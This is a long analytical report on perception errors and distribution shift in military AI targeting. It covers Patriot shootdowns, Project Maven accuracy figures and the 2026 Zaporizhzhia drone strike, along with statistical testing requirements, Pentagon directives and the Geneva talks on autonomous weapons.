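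Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, gives three reasons why autonomous weapons can't satisfy the rule of distinction. Their sensors may detect a human but "could not tell us much else". The law has no definition of a civilian that programmers could turn into code. And computers probably can't feasibly do the common-sense reasoning needed on a battlefield. The ICRC likewise argues that people must judge conduct, intentions and causes in the context of each attack, and wants to rule out autonomous weapons that target people.

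Sharkey's point about sensors depends on the state of the technology. *Bombs, Bots* replies that machines can already match clothing to enemy uniforms, and that attacking tanks or bunkers depends mostly on object recognition. Better cameras do less to answer his point about context. Trabucco and Heller divide the decision about a parked civilian truck into four steps: recognising a vehicle, recognising a truck, recognising that it is civilian, and recognising that it carries building supplies and not ammunition. If a tarpaulin covers the load, neither a soldier nor a machine can complete the last step by sight.

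The two sides are therefore partly addressing different failures. The advantages Arkin describes in machines would help most with wrong labels and hasty shots, while Sharkey and the ICRC are more concerned with protected status and with descriptions that leave out context. Machines could make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

To support Arkin's position, researchers would have to give soldiers and machines the same scenes, information and time, then count missed targets and the number of wrong attacks per thousand civilians encountered. The scenes should come from unfamiliar places, with few real targets, some disguised ones, and people who surrender or stop fighting. Beating soldiers on a balanced set of clear photographs would be weak evidence. Researchers would also have to report results for the groups of cases where performance is worst, because a good average can hide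 a fault that affects every copy of a system.

Sharkey's side needs evidence that soldiers actually make the contextual judgements it considers essential. Armies could record attacks that people called off, why they did so, and whether they were right. If soldiers often called off attacks because of something that no label or target profile covers, this would be strong evidence for human judgement. If they rarely did so under fire, the legal requirement would remain, but the argument that soldiers meet it better than machines would be much weaker.

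The human baseline can also improve. Trabucco and Heller propose studying how both machines and soldiers might get better at each task the law requires. Lewis reports that from 2009, the international force in Afghanistan considered risks to civilians more carefully when planning operations and used surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like. Based on the available data, civilian casualties seem to have fallen without any apparent loss of military effectiveness. A fair test would therefore compare the machine with soldiers who use those procedures, and include a third group in which soldiers use the machine's warnings to look for civilians they have missed.

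## Recorded errors in military use

This comparison needs records of machine errors in real wars, and few are public. The error with the fullest public investigation happened more than 20 years ago and killed aircrew rather than civilians.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify whatever the radar detects and show the crew each result as an icon on a screen. The system also sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF).

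During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that one aircraft had been classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot crew saw an icon indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The aircraft didn't answer the IFF signal, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

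The inquiry found many contributing factors. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments didn't show. A simpler, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery hadn't loaded those codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If the crew had waited to fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

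US Central Command put more weight on the aircraft's equipment, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder, the device that answers the IFF signal, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that a reply would have prevented the shot. But the lack of a reply was also one of the criteria for classifying an object as a hostile missile, so the classification and the IFF check weren't independent, and the transponder failure weakened both.

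The Register (2004) reported that on 2 April two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This must be the aircraft that the system took for a ballistic missile, since the other was the Tornado. Much less is public about the cause, as the Pentagon classified the board's full report. According to the published summary, there is often too little data to determine the exact causes of such incidents.

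The war in Iraq differed from the conditions that suited Patriot's way of working, though not from a training set of images, because Patriot applied criteria that people had programmed into it. The Defense Science Board describes a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software, which makes sense under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. This change in the mix of missiles and aircraft is label shift, and the board called the system "a poor match" for the conditions. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If the number was two million, two wrong shots would mean an error rate of one in a million.

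The operators' training also differed from what they faced in the field. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. The British inquiry found that the crew's training hadn't focused on identifying false alarms. Distribution shift was therefore a contributing cause in the Tornado case, alongside broken equipment and missing codes, and a possible contributing cause in the F/A-18C case.

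Patriot also did well at its main job of intercepting missiles. The board counted eight of the nine engagements against missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The other two of the 11 engagements in the board's summary were against friendly aircraft, so a review of only the missile engagements would have found nothing wrong with the system's recognition.

### Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone footage. Its detections now feed the Maven Smart System, a digital map on which a user can select a detected target, compare the available weapons and order a strike, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

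The best-known accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's reporting in 2024. According to the summary by York (2024) in *NYT*, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's figure falls to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary, gives the same 60% and 84% but for "objects", and describes the people as analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

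Neither summary gives the number of images, how long the analysts had to look at them, or how often the analysts or Maven reported a tank that wasn't there. Read literally, the percentages measure recall, so they don't show what share of Maven's reports were correct. Neither summary gives the analysts' score in snow, so it's unclear whether Maven falls further behind them there or snow hampers both.

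Even a large disadvantage in recall may not settle which is more useful, because software can search far more ground. Suppose analysts have time to examine only a share $c$ of a region, while Maven examines all of it. Maven then finds more tanks if

$$0.60 > 0.84\,c,$$

that is, if the analysts cover less than 71% of the region. In snow, the break-even point falls to 36%, even if people see as well in snow as anywhere else. This leaves out false alarms, which also grow with the area searched.

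Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026, has since given further figures in an interview with The Wire China. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, adds a figure from Maven's first deployment, in Somalia.

| Setting | What was reported | Maven | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | Share of detections that were wrong | More than half | Not reported |
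| 18th Airborne Corps | Tanks or objects identified | About 60% | 84% |
| Snow | Tanks identified | 30% | Not reported |
| Philippines | Accuracy | 30% or lower | Not reported |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores | 10–30% | Not reported |

The Somalia figure measures precision, the tank figures appear to measure recall, and "accuracy" and "detection scores" could mean either, so these numbers don't form a single series. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers found it hard to say whether their algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because they had no human baseline. The 84% may come from a separate exercise, but how it relates to Maven's own testing is unclear.

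Maven is the clearest military example of distribution shift. According to Manson, the algorithms had become good enough in desert conditions before they failed in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms couldn't recognise tanks or objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. The US team collected more satellite images, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms. The scores then began to recover without new hardware or a different theory of vision, which is good evidence that the training data were a large part of the problem.

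The snow and the green background were examples of covariate shift. The software may not have learned to recognise tanks at all, since Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the early software wasn't adapted to them either. More data hasn't solved every such problem. The US has since collected a very large set of images of Chinese ships, and the algorithms have sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that spray on a drone boat's lens could interrupt tracking.

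Nearly all this evidence comes from one journalist's reporting, so the book and the interviews don't independently confirm the earlier figures. She also reports a success from a live raid in Somalia, where an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. One would expect this benefit when people and machines make different errors.

No Maven recognition error has been publicly shown to have killed a civilian. In Somalia, operators disconnected the software because it worked poorly. It assessed each video frame separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and it picked up everything, which made its faults hard to miss. Operators may check better software less carefully. By 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps was using Maven to help find possible targets for Ukraine, and on its busiest day the corps passed on 267. One officer described approving the algorithm's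 conclusions with a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." That could be automation bias, or the detections could have been right. Outsiders cannot tell without a record of which detections were wrong.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia is the case closest to what critics of autonomous weapons fear. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone was heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

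Ukrainian officers, forensic investigators and drone experts say that people programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, and that its software then chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. They say the computer in the fatal attack wasn't encrypted, so they could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

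This is fairly strong evidence that the drone had no human pilot at the end. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could also lack an antenna, so the evidence that this one selected its own target is mainly the code. No independent laboratory seems to have published an analysis of that code. The reporters photographed computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but Meduza points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukraine also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, which is a good reason for others to examine the code, but not to assume that the investigators invented it.

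Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Whether the weapon was autonomous in the ICRC's sense depends on what counts as the target. The attack looks a little like terminal guidance because a person chose the petrol station, but if the investigators are right, nobody chose the tank.

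The failure occurred during the flight to the target, and nothing in the published account suggests that the software mistook the wall for a tank or misidentified a person. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If he's right, a reality gap might explain the crash. The simulator could have lacked walls like that one, or its simulated drone could have turned more sharply than the real one. But a gust of wind, damage or a faulty part could also explain it. Distribution shift is one possible cause, and no public evidence favours it over the others.

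Better perception wouldn't have made the attack lawful either, unless the station was a military objective. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. A drone that correctly identified the propane tank would still have hit a civilian object and might have killed more people. In that respect, the most serious error was choosing the petrol station as a target before the drone took off.

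### Ukrainian trials

Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister until shortly before the Times published its investigation, told the newspaper that Ukraine had also tested an entirely autonomous system. Meduza says that the tests took place in Russian-annexed Crimea and that nobody has reported any deaths from them.

The lack of recorded errors is weak evidence of safety. Ukrainian investigators can't inspect a strike site in Crimea because Russia controls access, and neither account gives the number of flights, the kinds of target or the number of misses. There may have been no errors, or there may have been errors that nobody recorded, so it isn't possible to say whether any link failed.

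The trials also seem more advanced than ordinary practice. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical in decisions to attack. Most AI-equipped drones on both sides still use the software only for terminal guidance, so their record would provide little evidence of how well software chooses targets on its own.

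### Cases with a weaker link to perception

Articles about AI errors in war often cite three other cases, but there is no good public evidence that a perception system mislabeled anything in any of them.

In February 2024, the United States struck targets in Iraq and Syria. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that Maven had helped locate potential targets for air strikes in both countries, and that people reviewed its output and authorised the response. Accounts differ on whether anyone can still determine the software's part in a particular strike. Even if it flagged a building, it may have been correct, and analysts may have chosen the building for other reasons. Distribution shift can't be confirmed or ruled out without knowing what the software detected and what was actually there.

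Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza, worked from data about people instead of images. According to a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, it scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The army disputed that account. A wrong score could lead to a civilian's death, but a sharper camera would not prevent the error, because the score is inferred from a person's records. Distribution shift can affect such scores too. If a system were trained on patterns of phone use in peacetime, it might give wrong scores to families who share or swap phones after fleeing their homes. No public evidence shows how many errors arose this way.

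The third case is the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. In the Australian magazine Inside Story, a reviewer of Manson's book puts the death toll at nearly 200 adults and children. Accounts attribute the strike mainly to human error and faulty intelligence. The reviewer cites reports that the intelligence databases may have been out of date, and suggests that AI targeting may have worked as intended and that the United States may have been willing to accept a high risk to civilians.

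If the records were out of date, this resembles concept shift, but the outdated information was in a database. There is no evidence that a classifier misread an image, so distribution shift in a perception system does not appear to have been the cause.

AI could still have contributed by speeding up targeting. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, and Manson reports that they used Maven together with Claude, Anthropic's language model. She says Claude was speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets in images. A faster process leaves less time to notice that a file is old. It isn't publicly known whether that happened at Minab.

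### Why the record is thin

Secrecy is the most obvious reason. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and that its budget is classified. According to Manson, even the companies that supply the software don't learn exactly how the military uses it. Jon Bateman, who once worked at the Pentagon and now studies AI, said in March 2026 that he wasn't sure how US forces were using AI in Iran.

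Strikes also destroy evidence. In Zaporizhzhia, reporters could photograph the computers inside two drones because some had failed to explode. A drone that works leaves less to examine, so investigators learn most from the ones that malfunction. The Tornado inquiry had much better evidence, including wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The two allied governments also shared a reason to find out why their own people had died. When a driver is killed on a road behind enemy lines, the family can rarely count on such an investigation.

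Armies have no general duty to publish their software's errors. No rule requires reports on targeting software like the crash reports that driverless car companies must file, so cases come to light through leaks, captured wreckage or an official's remarks, as with the US Air Force's 2021 test.

The military may already have better records. Some people told Manson that systems like Maven could improve accountability because every piece of data carries a tag that investigators can follow. These tags would help if the log kept the original image, the software's label and score, and what the reviewer did with them. The public would benefit only if someone outside the chain of command could see the log.

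Supporters and critics of military AI can both interpret individual cases to suit their views. Kraus describes a Maven team member who claimed that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone video hadn't been delayed. But the analysts there mostly misinterpreted what they saw, and better detection might not have corrected that. Critics, in turn, can't calculate an error rate from Zaporizhzhia or the Patriot shootdowns, because no army publishes how often such systems correctly leave civilians and friendly aircraft alone.

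## Testing before use, and the rules that require it

Armies could measure such an error rate before they use a weapon, by putting civilian vehicles and friendly aircraft in front of it and counting how often it reports a target. But if the errors are rare, a short test will probably contain none of them.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a detector wrongly reports a share $p$ of the civilian vehicles it meets, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of no errors in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

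$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system completes a series of trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Thirty live firings without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. If Patriot's error rate against friendly aircraft in 2003 was one in a million, ruling out a higher rate would have taken about three million trials without an error.

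A camera records 30,000 frames in 17 minutes, but those frames aren't independent. Suppose a team films 300 vehicles for 100 frames each, and errors on frames of the same vehicle have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$. With $m$ frames per vehicle, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{30{,}000}{50.5} \approx 594,$$

so the bound is about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000.

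The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. If a system made no errors in 30,000 trials, but only 300 of them took place in snow and the rest in desert, its error rate in snow could still be 1%. Where 80% of the images show snow, its overall error rate could then be 0.8%, which is 80 times the bound that the test seemed to establish. More desert trials wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about snow, and the test gives no bound for a condition it left out, such as a new kind of camouflage.

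### Checking the simulator

A computer can run 30,000 simulated trials overnight, but a result with no errors puts an upper limit only on the error rate in the simulator. Testers can check whether the result also holds in the real world by recreating real trials in the simulator, with the same vehicles, positions and light, and running the same software on the real and simulated versions.

Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, propose several ways to compare the two. They work at the chip maker NVIDIA and have robot arms in mind, but their measures would also suit a detector. The simplest is the gap in success rates. Another, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), checks whether the simulator puts different systems in the right order. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of system $i$ and there are $N$ systems, then

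$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,|R_i - R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\}.$$

The three vision networks that Marangola and colleagues tried on the peg task show why testers need both measures. The simulator ranked the best network first and reversed only the other two, whose real scores differ by just 6.7 points, so the MMRV is low, at 4.5 points. But simulated and real success rates differ by about 50 points on average, which made the simulator useless for judging whether the network it ranked first was good enough.

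A system can have the same success rate in simulation and in the real world even if the simulator misses many of its real failures. Suppose a system is tested on 100 scenes, once in simulation and once in reality. It fails five scenes in both settings, another five only in simulation and another five only in reality. Its success rate is 90% in each setting, but the simulator missed half of the real failures. Testers therefore have to compare the runs pair by pair. Yang and colleagues also suggest comparing the whole path of a movement, which can expose a mismatch before it causes a failure. For a detector, the equivalent would be comparing bounding boxes and confidence scores frame by frame. Their paper is a proposal without results, and it relies on an NVIDIA simulator.

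The number of real runs also limits what any amount of simulation can show. Let $d$ be the share of scenes in which the system passes in simulation but fails in reality. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d.$$

After 30,000 simulated runs without a failure, $p_{\text{sim}}$ is at most about 0.01%. But if the testers checked the simulator with 100 paired runs and found no such mismatch, $d$ could still be 3%, and so could the real failure rate. A million more simulated runs wouldn't rule that out. Simulation is probably more useful for finding faults than for proving that there are none, because testers can take each simulated failure to the range and see whether it happens there too.

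### Stress tests and opposing teams

In a stress test, engineers change one condition at a time, often making it steadily worse until the system fails. Yang and colleagues list five things to vary: the position of objects, their number, surface textures, lighting and the position of the camera. They cite earlier work in which changes in lighting and camera position lowered success rates by 30–50%. A weapon would also need tests in fog, snow and dust, from different heights, and on vehicles with damage or improvised armour. If each condition has its own pass mark, a system can't pass on a good average when it does badly in one of them. The test can also give commanders a limit, such as the minimum visibility for a launch.

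Conditions can also occur together. Five properties with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, and showing an error rate below 1% in every one takes about 307,000 trials without an error. Sixteen well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of settings at least once, but testing only those sixteen could miss a fault that appears only when snow, low sun and a scratched lens are all present.

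Random trials are a poor guide to worst-case error, because an enemy chooses the conditions. An opposing team can instead look for ways to fool the system, as the Marines did when they hid from DARPA's robot under a cardboard box. The team should be independent of the developers, who know which tricks they trained the system against and usually want it to pass. If the team finds no way to fool the system, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the team's attempts aren't a random sample of what an enemy would try. The result shows only that those people failed in the time they had, so a test report should include how long they worked and how much they knew about the software.

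### Staged release and retesting

An army can also put a system into service in stages. At first the software might run alongside soldiers, recording what it would have reported but unable to fire. This tests it at the real front instead of on a test range, though somebody still has to establish what each object was. The army could next allow it to fire where there are no civilians, and only later in harder places. Waymo built its record on public roads by expanding gradually in a similar way. The army needs to set a pass mark for each stage in advance, such as 3,000 independent civilian vehicles without a false alarm, because otherwise a commander under pressure can call any result good enough.

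After an update, the old trials strictly no longer count, because they tested different software. Engineers usually rerun a fixed set of tests to check that nothing has got worse. This catches familiar faults, but developers who see the same tests every month will eventually tune the system to them, so testers need to withhold some new scenes from them. Software that hasn't changed also needs retesting, because of drift after fielding.

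### Directive 3000.09

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires realistic developmental and operational testing to provide enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. When developers change a weapon after its initial operational test, testers must check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this if the military need is urgent.

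The directive's reference to realistic environments and adaptive opponents covers both natural distribution shift and deliberate deception. However, the directive sets no error rate or number of trials, so "sufficient confidence" could mean 30 error-free trials or 30,000.

The directive's text may soon change. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, to be ready within 90 days. The government hadn't published one by late September. The directive's definitions, which determine which weapons need senior approval, are also in dispute. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Noah Tan, 2026) argues for updating them rather than starting again.

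### Less testing, or faster testing

In 1983, Congress created an office in the Pentagon, now called the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

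The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so testing can continue, but fewer independent people now check whether those tests are realistic. That may be the most important check for a detector, because even a large, careful test can mislead if its conditions are similar to those in the detector's training data.

A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 applies similar reasoning to weapons and other equipment used against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, accept test results from other parts of the military, and issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. According to the Pentagon's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace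 Sovereignty*, once equipment has passed a safety review for a particular setup and purpose, the services may review it again only if a "material change" brings a new risk.

There is a good argument for this, because a base that waits months for approval has no protection in the meantime, and repeating an identical test adds little. Whether it's safe for a perception system depends on what officials count as a material change. Moving a system from a desert base to a snowy airport doesn't change the equipment, but much of the old test evidence no longer applies.

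The Pentagon also wants to use combat as a test. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter about Project Agincourt, an effort to adopt autonomous systems faster. According to the letter, the military will use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to buy in large numbers. Under the plan, commanders in the Pacific and Europe would also choose different mixes of systems, which could help with distribution shift if each commander tests locally. But combat performance is a risky measure, because units tend to notice the enemy vehicles they destroyed more reliably than the civilians they hit by mistake.

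KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six had identified risks of using their system in real operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages this. Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, an army is unlikely to discover that a system's test results no longer reflect how it performs.

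### Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine in advance whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This requirement binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine and Britain. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Turkey have not joined, though the United States reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

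The words "in some or all circumstances" in Article 36 suit perception systems well. A reviewer can't tell whether a weapon is able to distinguish tanks from lorries in winter without results from winter, so an honest review needs separate tests for different conditions. But Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method or a minimum amount of testing, or require anyone outside the government to take part. A state can also keep the result of its review secret.

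It's also less clear what happens when a weapon stays the same but its surroundings change. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation at the UN talks on autonomous weapons emphasized legal reviews, including reviews after substantive modifications to an existing system. Reviews triggered by modifications would cover a retrained classifier, but they might not cover an unchanged classifier used in a new country.

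Hegseth's memo sets a general target of ten days for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. The ten days start only when the lawyers have the information they need, so they can still insist on seeing test results first. Once the ten days have started, though, they have little time to order new tests.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

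At their conference of 16–20 November 2026, nations gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Anews reports that a binding protocol remains possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) notes that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement that year.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, blames both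 countries. Diplomats gave The Guardian a somewhat different account, summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. They said the Russians deliberately dragged out the talks, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept.

The United States opposed a commitment to binding rules. It largely prefers each state to set its own controls in line with the existing law of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of another Guardian article. It also wanted any negotiations to last five years, while the Red Cross wanted one, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Turkey went further in the earlier expert talks, where it said the experts' work shouldn't become a step towards a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript.

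On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed immediate negotiations. A group of 50 states led by Ireland had suggested 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of binding rules in September, while *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gives nearly 100. The 163 states that backed a UN resolution in October called for an "instrument", which may or may not be legally binding. Sources also disagree about France and Germany. Bot Mutiny lists both among the 50 led by Ireland, but RBC-Ukraine lists both among the opponents of binding law. HeadTopics reports that France was seeking a mixture of binding and non-binding rules, which may partly explain the disagreement.

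The American preference for national rules has some merit, because Directive 3000.09 is more specific about realistic testing than a text that 128 states must accept is likely to be. But the US government can rewrite the directive within 90 days. A treaty would be harder to change, but under the consensus rule Russia or the United States can block one. States could negotiate a treaty in another forum, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, though it would bind only those that joined.

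### Which proposals deal with distribution shift

The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. It contrasts an autonomous weapon with a bullet, whose path a shooter can predict. Of the main proposals, its ban on unpredictable weapons addresses distribution shift most directly, but states would have to agree on what "unpredictable" means. Testers can measure how often a detector errs in snow, but they can't predict its next error. A ban on every weapon that sometimes behaves unexpectedly would therefore rule out nearly all autonomous weapons. A workable version might ban those whose error rate nobody has measured in the conditions where they will be used.

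The text that the experts adopted in September 2026 moved in the opposite direction. According to Tan's summary for Xinhua, American and Russian diplomats had several clauses removed on the last day. One required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and another required people to review targets selected by AI before a strike. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, citing Human Rights Watch, adds that the text also lost references to the weapons' design and development. It kept a general statement that human judgement and control are necessary to comply with the law of war, but lost the clauses that dealt most directly with perception.

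| Proposal | In the September text? | Effect on distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | Removed | Direct, if testers measure it in the conditions of use |
| Human review of targets before a strike | Removed | Helps if the reviewer has evidence besides the doubtful image |
| Human judgement and control | Kept | Indirect, through the choice of place and time |
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Not reported, sought by the Red Cross | Direct, but needs a definition |
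| Ban on weapons that target people | Not reported, sought by the Red Cross | Removes one of the hardest recognition tasks, but leaves errors about vehicles |

Some delegations had tried to keep the technical content. Another United Nations transcript shows that one delegation asked to restore the word "realistic" to a paragraph on simulations, because realistic simulations help people judge whether they can use a weapon lawfully. The delegation also suggested "adequately predictable" as a compromise.

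An earlier draft, the expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), would bar states from acquiring autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in compliance" with the law of war. It would still allow a weapon whose detector works in the desert but fails in snow, because that weapon can be used lawfully in some places. The draft separately requires every use to be lawful, but commanders can comply only if they know where the detector fails.

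Human control therefore can't replace testing. A commander choosing where and when to launch needs the error rate for that place and season, and a person reviewing a blurred image needs to know how often the software is wrong about such images. The new expert group could connect human control to testing by limiting each weapon to conditions in which it has passed a test. Other states would find it hard to verify compliance, because armies usually keep test results secret.
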